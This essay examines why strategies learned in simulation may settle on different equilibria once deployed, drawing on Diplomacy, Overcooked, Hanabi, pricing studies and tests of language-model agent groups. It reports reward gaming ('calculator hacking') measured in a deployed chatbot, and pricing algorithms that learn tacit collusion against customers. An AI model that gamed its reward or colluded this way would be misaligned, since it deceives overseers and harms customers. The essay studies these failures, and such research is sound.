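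The theorem leaves open the possibility that a learning rule brings players to equilibrium from every starting point. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a disc in which every interior point drifts upwards, slows down near the edge and stops there. If the edge represents the ring, every path ends at an equilibrium. But V must have the same value at the top and bottom edges, so it cannot keep falling along a path that starts just above the bottom edge and ends at the top. Small disturbances could then push players from the top around the edge to the bottom, and they would cross the disc again. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, compares such a path to one on which an adversary manipulates a computer's rounding errors until the system appears to cycle.

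Games with a ring of equilibria are exceptional, but the theorem also has a version for near-equilibria that is not confined to them. For some ε > 0, there is a game with no rule that both keeps players in place at every ε-equilibrium and converges in the same sense, with ε-equilibria in place of exact ones. Such games have positive measure, so payoffs drawn at random have some chance of producing one. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the paper's computations extend the result for the ring game up to an ε of about 0.09. This version makes a stronger assumption, because players must stop as soon as nobody can gain more than ε.

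A game without ties always has a Nash convergent rule, but the one Milionis and colleagues construct doesn't help find equilibria. It moves players straight towards an equilibrium chosen in advance, at a speed proportional to how much they could gain by switching strategies. Anyone using it must already know an equilibrium, and it would hardly ever lead to the others.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance, as most machine learning does. A rule that jumps to random profiles until one has low regret will eventually find a near-equilibrium, though it can take exponentially long. Still, a run that keeps moving may be working correctly, and more time may not settle it. The deployed agents may keep moving too, in which case a list of equilibria would not describe what they do. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose using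 both the game and its learning dynamics to describe its outcomes, including the cycles play can move through.

### Which equilibria matter?

An unreported equilibrium matters if the deployed agents might reach it, would stay there for a long time, and would cause enough harm there to change a decision about deploying them. By this standard, most of the million equilibria of the meeting game don't need to be reported.

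How likely agents are to reach an equilibrium depends on how they learn in deployment, which may differ from how they learned in the simulator. The more groups of agents are deployed, the more likely it is that at least one reaches it. Suppose a company releases separate groups of agents in 500 towns, and each group has a 1 per cent chance of settling on a harmful convention. About five towns will end up with it. Ten simulated runs would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, even if their learning rule and starting points matched those in deployment.

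How long the harm lasts depends on how stable the equilibrium is. Once everyone in the single population hunts stag, more than a quarter of them would have to switch to hare, perhaps during an outage, before the rest followed. If everyone hunts hare, more than three quarters would have to switch to stag. A population that suffers frequent shocks will therefore spend more of its time hunting hare. The boundary between the two basins is the unstable mixed equilibrium, where three quarters hunt stag, so an analyst may want to compute it even though no population stays there.

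Ranking equilibria by the players' payoffs can miss harm to people who are not players. For example, collusion between pricing programs may rank first because it is the best equilibrium for their owners, even though it is the worst for customers.

### Searching for different equilibria on purpose

Reward randomisation trains agents first on altered payoffs, then on the original ones. In the stag hunt, suppose each run starts with a random payoff for hare between 0 and 4. If hare pays h, agents switch to stag whenever more than a fraction h/4 of them already hunt it, so on average half of all starting points lead to stag. When the original payoffs return, a population in which everyone hunts stag continues to do so. The chance of missing the stag equilibrium in all ten runs falls from 5.6 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

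A diversity objective gives agents a bonus for behaving differently from agents in earlier runs. If the first run ended with hare, the next might add 1.5 to the payoff for stag. Stag then earns more whenever more than three eighths of the population already hunts it, so its basin grows from 25 to 62.5 per cent of starting populations. The analyst must remove the bonus and resume training before reporting the result, because the new behaviour might not last without it. The definition of "different" also affects which equilibria the search finds. Cars could earn a bonus for taking corners a little wider while still keeping to the left, without ever finding the equilibrium in which they all keep to the right.

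Both methods make it easier to find equilibria with small basins, but neither can show that every equilibrium has been found. They also distort how often runs reach each equilibrium, so estimating how often deployed agents would hunt stag still requires runs with the original payoffs. Both methods will still miss an equilibrium with no basin, because agents leave it once normal training resumes.

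### Bounding the worst outcome instead

An analyst who is mainly worried about bad outcomes can try to prove that no equilibrium is worse than some limit.

| | Second yields | Second goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers crash if both go. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes a third of the time, so they crash in one encounter in nine.

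In a larger game it may be impossible to list every Nash equilibrium, but the wider set of correlated equilibria is easier to compute with. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities over profiles, known to the players. A mediator uses them to draw a profile at random and tells each player only their own part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each player's part is drawn independently. As Gilboa and Zemel explain, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, so most of the questions that are hard for Nash equilibria take only polynomial time for correlated ones. Finding the most harmful correlated equilibrium is a standard linear programming problem, with one unknown for each profile in the table.

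At the crossing, the highest crash probability in any correlated equilibrium is 20 per cent. It occurs when the mediator tells both drivers to go a fifth of the time and only one of them the rest of the time. A driver who hears "go" thinks there is a one-third chance that the other heard it too, which makes going and yielding equally good. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so none can have a crash probability above 20 per cent, though the worst Nash equilibrium reaches only 11 per cent.

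Payoff errors widen the gap. If each payoff might be wrong by as much as 0.1, the analyst must allow a regret of 0.2 for the coverage theorem to apply.

| What the analyst considers | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibria of the simulated game | 11% |
| Nash equilibria of every game within 0.1 of it | 16% |
| All profiles with a regret of 0.2 or less | 22% |
| Correlated equilibria with the same tolerance | 28% |

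An analyst who wants a guarantee about the real game needs the 16 per cent figure, which is easy to compute for this small game, but its equivalent is generally hard to compute for large ones. The 28 per cent figure is safe and practical to compute, but it might lead a developer to reject an acceptable system.

Searching and bounding work well together because a search can show that a bad equilibrium exists, and a bound can show that none is worse than a certain level. If a search of the simulated game finds the 11 per cent equilibrium and linear programming gives a limit of 20 per cent, the worst equilibrium in that game is between 11 and 20 per cent. The analyst can then decide whether to do more work to narrow that range.

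In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested how quickly spurious near-equilibria disappear as payoff estimates improve. They generated 100 games from each of eight classes, with 300 to 350 pure profiles per game, and did not test mixed profiles. In random zero-sum games, the spurious profiles disappeared steadily as the tolerance shrank. In two other classes, Grab the Dollar and Dispersion, each game had a tolerance below which none remained. The same is true of the drivers' game from the first section, where every pure profile has a regret of either 0 or 6, so any tolerance below 6 leaves only the two pure equilibria.

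### What can be learned without a list

An analyst can estimate some properties of a game without knowing its equilibria. Cousins and colleagues show that this is possible for any property that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest payoff error. The multiple is 2 for regret and 1 for the players' average payoff, the worst-off player's payoff, and the lowest payoff a player can get from a given strategy. The highest and lowest values of these properties over all profiles are just as easy to estimate.

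No equilibrium can give a player less than the best payoff that player can guarantee, and this holds even for equilibria the analyst never found. In the stag hunt, hunting hare guarantees a payoff of 3. If the simulated payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.1, every equilibrium of the real game still pays each player at least 2.9. This bound doesn't limit harm to people outside the game.

Other measures of welfare are harder to estimate. The geometric mean of the players' payoffs is very sensitive to errors when one payoff is near zero. If two players get 0 and 1, the mean is 0, but overestimating the first payoff by 0.01 raises the mean to 0.1.

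Properties that depend on which equilibria exist can be impossible to estimate reliably. Cousins and colleagues give the example of the price of anarchy, which compares welfare at equilibrium with the best possible welfare. They conclude that no estimator can be sure to converge to it, because it can jump when payoffs change slightly. In the A/B game with a true x of zero, the estimated worst equilibrium payoff would keep jumping between almost 0 and 1 as the sign of the error in x changed, however many runs the analyst made. Taking the worst payoff over all near-equilibria avoids the jump and gives a cautious estimate close to 0, whichever sign the error has.

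## What happened when strategies from simulation met people and markets?

Board games are a clean test of whether simulated strategies work against people, because a simulator can reproduce the rules exactly. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, though they still need allies to make progress. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores add up to 100 per cent, so seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent each.

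Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely against copies of itself, using no data from human games. They first tried it on a zero-sum, two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Adjusted to reduce the effect of luck, its overall average was 78 per cent.

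DORA was nevertheless far from equilibrium. A program trained to beat it won about 90 per cent of their games. The human players did not match this, although they could practise against DORA as often as they liked. As with the poker programs, good results against strong opponents were little evidence that DORA was hard to exploit.

In the seven-player game, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program built from human games. The "human-started" agent used DORA's general method but began from networks trained on human games. Throughout training, it chose its candidate moves from the human-based network.

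| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The most likely explanation is a different equilibrium. Two allies who attack a third player must agree on which unit attacks and which supports it, and a support order fails unless it matches the attack exactly. Either choice can be stable within a group, but a newcomer who expects the other one will fail. Neither wrong payoffs nor a lack of human data alone can explain the result, because the two DORA runs differed only in their random seed and still did badly against each other. The evidence does not prove this explanation, because DORA's training method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium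 with seven players, and Bakhtin and colleagues measured exploitability only in the two-player game.

### Anchoring training to human play

Starting from human games does not by itself keep an agent close to human conventions. When Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, let such an agent train freely against itself, its play drifted away from that of people. They therefore added a penalty that applies throughout training. Each simulated player maximises

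$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where π is the players' behaviour, τᵢ is a fixed model that imitates people, and the second term grows as player i's behaviour departs from that model. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the expected payoff Q(a) of each action is fixed, the best compromise is to choose action a with a probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people choose A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and B earns 0.01 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 11 per cent of the time, almost as people do. With λ at 0.0001, it almost always chooses B. If A and B earn the same, it keeps the human proportions for any λ above zero. The penalty therefore has most influence when conventions have equal payoffs, where training without it would choose between them by chance.

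The new agent, Diplodocus, plans as if λ varied from player to player, with some opponents more human-like than others. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, which lets it play strongly while still planning for opponents who follow human conventions.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games.

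| Agent | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points |
| Best reply to the imitation model | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, so a method that had beaten top players in the two-player game produced a roughly average agent in this one. The two versions of Diplodocus came first and third. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than the agent in the third row. That agent simply learned to do well against imitations of people, so much of the improvement over DORA may come from having any model of human play. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

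### When a partner makes mistakes

In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help a player who has prepared for the worst. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a cooperative game, in which both players receive the same payoff. In its examples, when the human errs, the agent gets 7 instead of the 3 it expected in the zero-sum game, but only 1 instead of 8 in the cooperative game.

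They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents, and others with a model that imitated people. They collected about 16 games between people on each of five kitchen layouts, built that model from some of the games, and used the rest to build a second human model for testing every agent. The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse with the second human model.

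Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with a single type of agent. The agents trained with the human model did better than the others in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it shrank because people learned to work around an inflexible partner, which the simulated human could not do.

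Part of the mismatch again came from a difference in equilibrium. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves usually learned a strategy that relied on everyone walking in one particular direction, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave way. But people also made mistakes and changed their behaviour as they played, so they often weren't playing an equilibrium strategy.

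One remedy is to train an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of its method, CoMeDi, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat 3.25, the average score people reached with an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

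More conventions do not help if the simulator misrepresents what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners who all pursued the game's official score added onions to the tomato soup anyway, which made it worthless. The simulator's payoffs were wrong because they included only the game's rewards, while the person also cared about something else.

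### Coordinating with a stranger

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for strategies that would work with an unfamiliar partner without any data on that partner's behaviour. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, each gets a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers worth 1, but which one varies between training runs. Because nothing distinguishes the nine, agents from different runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can both identify.

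Other-play finds such strategies by relabelling the game at random for each agent during training. It shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers, so an agent and its partner cannot learn to both choose "lever 4". The developer must know which parts of the game are interchangeable.

Hu and colleagues applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints about colour or number. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so shuffling them discourages private codes such as "a blue hint means play your fifth card". For each training method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents and paired them with one another. The extra task in the table is predicting whether a card is playable.

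| Training method | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a developer who tested each agent only with itself would have seen no reason to prefer one method to another.

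Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They scored an average of 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When Hu and colleagues compared games played with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 cases, tied in two and did worse in three.

The self-play agent in this test coordinated well with agents from other training runs, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it scored less than half as much with people. Success across runs is therefore a useful minimum requirement, but it does not reliably predict success with humans. The same caution applies to the NOMAD driving agents from the first section, which also did well with agents from other runs.

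### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

In markets, successful coordination may be the problem. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Each seller chose from 15 prices and could see both prices from the previous period. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the profit gain

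$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where π̄ is the average profit after training, πᴺ the profit at the one-period Nash equilibrium and πᴹ the profit of a monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion.

Across the learning and experimentation rates that Calvano and colleagues tried, the gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In their main experiment, it fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When they forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. This temporary price war typically made the cut unprofitable. In about half of the sessions of the main experiment, both algorithms played best replies to each other, and on average they gave up only 0.2 per cent of the best possible payoff. The high prices were therefore close to an equilibrium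 of the repeated game and not simply the result of a failure to learn.

These algorithms had trained together, whereas rival firms would normally train theirs separately. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) paired algorithms from different training runs in a market with the same costs and demand. The gain had averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 during training, depending on costs, but fell to about zero with an unfamiliar rival. Even pairs that had settled on the same high price often punished price cuts differently, so each algorithm responded wrongly to the other's behaviour, the same mismatch as between the two DORA runs.

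Collusion returned if the algorithms kept learning in the new market, but so slowly that Eschenbaum and colleagues thought it unlikely to be feasible in practice. In some settings, high prices survived a change of rival when each algorithm could see only its own previous price. This restriction forced the algorithms to learn simpler patterns, which depended less on a particular partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms coordinating on the design of their algorithms, as well as on prices.

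### Does simulated collusion depend on unrealistic training?

In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, training took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes the same comparison for German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour and a million periods would take over a century. It attributes part of the delay to experimentation. A rival that is still experimenting sets prices at random and does not punish price cuts, so an algorithm has no reason to keep its own price high. Collusion can emerge only once the experimenting has largely stopped.

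Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that training takes a long time, but pointed out that profits start to rise long before it ends. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that in many industries the losses during training would bankrupt the firm or get its managers fired. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined in detail how Q-learning works and concluded that it reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

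*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that some studies found collusion depends on details of the algorithm, and that one found no collusion when the algorithms experimented enough. It also reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Calvano and colleagues tested a wide range of settings rather than one favourable case, but only within a single family of algorithms.

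Work from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the objection about time without removing it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some of the runs. Firms could also skip learning in the market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment that lets people hand their pricing to an algorithm already trained in simulation. Everyone is offered the same algorithm, which avoids the mismatch that Eschenbaum and colleagues found. In a real market, the equivalent would be competing firms buying the same pretrained software.

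### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened to the stations' margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In a 2020 draft, they reported that margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, the draft showed no change in margins when only one station adopted the software and a 28 per cent rise when both did.

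This pattern resembles the simulations, in which high prices also require two algorithms that respond to each other. It also counts against the more innocent explanation that the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, because stations without competitors should then have benefited as well.

However, the study had no direct record of who used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in measures associated with algorithmic pricing. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, for example because they expect margins to rise anyway. The study therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. This isolates the software's effect only if the headquarters' decision did not affect margins in another way, such as through a new pricing policy introduced at the same time.

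Even if the estimate is right, it does not show whether the software raised margins by punishing price cuts, as the simulated algorithms did, because the data contain prices but not source code. Margins rose gradually, which is consistent with learning, but far faster than Q-learning could have raised them at one price change an hour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also raise the possibility that rivals coordinated through a shared software supplier. Summarizing the evidence, they say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

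*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices as substantial and cites other field studies. In work by Brown and MacKay, faster pricing technology at some firms raised prices for all sellers. A study by Musolff found pricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. The simulations therefore seem to have been right that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, but it is still unknown whether the algorithms do so in the way the simulations predicted.

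### Tax and redistribution rules designed in simulation

Some researchers use simulated players to design the rules of a game and then try the rules on people. Raphael Koster and co-authors did this in 2022 with an investment game in which players start with unequal amounts of money and can contribute to a common fund. They trained simulated players to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning to find a way to divide the fund that these players would vote for. This rule partly compensated players who started with less and gave little to those who contributed little. When new groups of people tried it alongside rules designed by humans, a majority voted for it.

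The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and co-authors introduced in 2020, used simulated workers who learned to maximise their own payoffs instead of imitating people. In simulation, its tax policy improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the best alternative, a standard formula from economics. In tests with people, the policy only roughly matched the formula on this trade-off, although it did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

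The contrast fits the results from Diplomacy and Overcooked, where training with a model of human behaviour also helped. But the two projects being contrasted used different games and different measures of success, so their results cannot show that imitation made the difference.

### Commercial failures rarely become public

The published cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often simulated strategies succeed in practice. Academic researchers have good reason to report a failure when they can also offer a remedy, as with Diplodocus and other-play. A company that loses money on a bidding strategy it developed in simulation has little reason to tell its competitors. A company whose pricing software has learned to collude has even less reason to disclose it, since doing so would attract the attention of competition authorities. Calvano and colleagues note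 that firms typically do not disclose the details of their pricing software, and in the German study, researchers had to infer even which stations were using such software.

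## How well do tests of language-model agents predict how deployed groups of agents behave?

Language models, programs that generate text, become agents when developers connect them to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Companies have started to deploy several of these agents together, usually after testing them in simulation. Most of these tests measure how often a single agent succeeds or misbehaves. Only two of the most directly relevant studies measure which equilibrium a group reaches, and both do so entirely in simulation.

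### Real agents in a virtual environment

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains how an organisation can test a group of agents that it controls. The agents run in a virtual environment with the same models, instructions, tools and memory that they will have in deployment. Software responds to what the agents do, and sometimes another language model generates what happens next. The simulation also includes the channels through which the agents communicate and the controls that restrict them.

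This avoids a problem with simulated Diplomacy or Overcooked, where researchers had to guess how the human players would behave. But it works only if the organisation controls every player. Otherwise, the organisation still has to simulate customers and other companies' agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend running the whole group over time, because an agent's decisions depend on the messages and events it has already seen. They warn that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They also list simplifications that weaken external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Several of these can change an equilibrium in any simulated game. Offering agents fewer tools removes strategies, short runs change the horizon, and tidy inputs change what the players know. A more detailed simulator doesn't necessarily solve this, because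 added complexity makes it harder to calibrate to a particular workplace.

One proposal is to move agents from simulation to an isolated sandbox, then to a small pilot, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. Even the pilot can give misleading results, since the extra human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

### A safety factor assumes that the equilibrium stays the same

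Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n to allow for inaccuracies in the simulation. If 0.1 per cent of orders go wrong in simulation and n is 5, the developer should expect 0.5 per cent to go wrong in deployment. They leave the size of n to judgement, with larger factors for more complex settings.

Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a fixed factor makes sense if deployment is a somewhat harsher version of the simulation, but it is much harder to justify if the deployed agents might settle at a different equilibrium. Suppose warehouse agents have two stable ways of dividing up their work. With the first, 0.1 per cent of orders go wrong, and with the second, 20 per cent do. If every simulated group adopts the first, a deployed group that adopts the second will have 200 times the simulated failure rate. If 5 per cent of deployed groups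 adopt the second, the average failure rate is about 1.1 per cent. Multiplying the simulated rate by 11 would predict that average correctly, but the rate for any particular group would be either 0.1 or 20 per cent.

An accurate simulator does not by itself justify a small safety factor, because even a tiny payoff error can change the equilibrium, as in the A/B game. A developer who uses a safety factor needs a reason to expect the same equilibrium in deployment, such as a margin more than twice the largest payoff error and a learning process that reaches that equilibrium from almost any starting point. The developer also needs measurements of how much simulated and real failure rates have differed in similar deployments. Some now exist, but they are for single agents.

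### Measured errors for single agents

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

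The predictions were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. In the worst error for GPT-5.4, the actual rate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training reward, was 21 times the predicted rate (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7). Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

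Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it usually did better when a rate changed by half or more. The study measures average behaviour, one reply at a time. Its design does not let users adapt to the new model, so it provides no evidence about equilibria.

A correction factor that suits one model may not suit another. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents had to fill in software commands. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, while that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. Predicting the Chinese error rate from the English one would mean multiplying by about 2 for GPT-5 and by more than 8 for Qwen3-Next-80B. A developer who chose between them on the English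 results would have picked the one that did worse in Chinese. These error rates are for single agents. The paper sorts the differences between simulation and reality into what an agent observes, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and what it gets rewarded for. It has no separate category for other players who adapt.

Simulated customers are another source of error. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the simulator that gave the highest success rate.

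The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people, and hardly ever sent a short one. But the agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. An attempt to make one simulator more human through better prompting made it less human on their overall index.

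τ-bench's automatic failure rate was also doubtful. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the automatic check had succeeded, and that a third of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Multiplying the failure rate by 1.6 would not correct these disagreements. This study also measures single-agent success, and its participants were acting out assigned requests, so they had little reason to look for ways to exploit the agent.

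### When the simulator shows no failures

Multiplying a simulator's failure rate by a safety factor doesn't help when the simulator shows no failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a home with remotely controlled lights. All 240 trials of a fixed set of commands passed in the simulator. In the real home, a camera recorded 42 failures, in which a light had not yet changed when it was checked, and the home's own software reported the wrong state in 20 trials. Once the lights had settled, every trial was correct. When an agent chose the commands, the camera recorded 12 failures in 32 trials.

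Williams and colleagues avoid zeros by adding half a failure to each count and one to the number of trials. That turns 0 out of 240 into about 0.2 per cent, which a developer would have to multiply by 84 to reach the 17.5 per cent that the camera recorded. A developer who cared only about the final state of the lights would not need to adjust the test result.

A delay of less than a second is harmless for one lamp, but in a group of agents, another agent might read the old state and act on it. The real players would then have different information from the simulated ones, which can be enough to remove an equilibrium.

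Checking with a second simulator did not help. Both simulators passed all 120 cases that both could judge, including 21 in which the real light had failed. A risk estimate based on earlier physical trials in the home was more useful, predicting later failures better than a simple baseline in all eleven test sessions. But results from one home may not apply to another. At two other sites, where the software waited for the device to confirm a change, the reported state was never wrong. Zhan and colleagues measure whether devices obey commands, so their results do not show whether several agents are in equilibrium.

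### Changing only the rules

An operator can also change how a group of agents behaves by changing a rule. Chen (2026) tested this in *Institutional Red-Teaming* with a game in which three agents hold 12 units between them and must contribute enough to reach a target. Under one rule, a shortfall has no consequence until the last round, when it eliminates everyone. The other rules each eliminate one agent after every failed round: a random one, the one the group votes out, the poorest or the richest. Chen kept everything else the same and ran 33,924 games with groups built from seven models. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the models.

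| Model | All at the end | Random | Voted out | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 under the first rule and deployed it with voting would see eliminations rise from almost none to 47 per cent. The developer could not have predicted this increase by applying a safety factor to the test result.

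The wording of a rule also affected behaviour. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, groups eliminated the poorest agent in 81 per cent of games when the instructions named it as the one at risk, and in 22 per cent when they did not, although the payoffs were identical. In repeated play, agents who had not been told the rule worked it out from earlier eliminations, and hiding it gradually stopped protecting the poorest agent.

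Chen also compares each group with a program that plays the safest equilibrium available under the rule, with occasional random slips. When the rule eliminated the poorest agent, groups from all seven models had unsafe outcomes more often than this program, by 11 to 67 percentage points. Chen interprets the gap as a measure of equilibrium selection, which requires the groups to be at or near an equilibrium. Unsafe outcomes could also result from agents' mistakes. Checking whether any agent could have gained by changing its strategy would help to distinguish equilibrium selection from mistakes. The comparison was also made only in the simulator, so it doesn't show what deployed groups would do.

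### Groups can have biases that their members do not show

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) provides the clearest measurement of equilibrium selection. In its game, 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of ten letters as a name. Both gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five meetings and is not told that it belongs to a larger group.

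Groups built from each of four models settled on a single name, in most cases within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 did so too. Everyone using the same name is a strict equilibrium, and the ten possible names are equally good, so by chance alone each would win about a tenth of the time. But some names won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models.

Groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had favourite names even though the individual agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, when they had no memories. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause of this bias in a simpler version with only two names, such as M and Q. Agents nearly always kept the same name after one successful meeting and nearly always switched after one failure. The bias appeared in the third meeting. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M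 again 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had failed first with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, which made it more successful, and the group converged on it.

So individual agents do have the bias, but only after certain experiences. A tester could in principle find it by giving a single agent every possible memory. This is feasible with two names and five remembered meetings, which allow 4⁵ = 1,024 memories, but with ten names there are ten billion. Running the group takes much less computation to find the memories that matter.

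Conventions could also change after they had formed. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used the other name, the whole group switched. Overturning a favoured name took a larger minority than overturning an unfavoured one. A simulation without such agents would not show this switch, and deployed agents may well encounter some, such as an older program that nobody can update.

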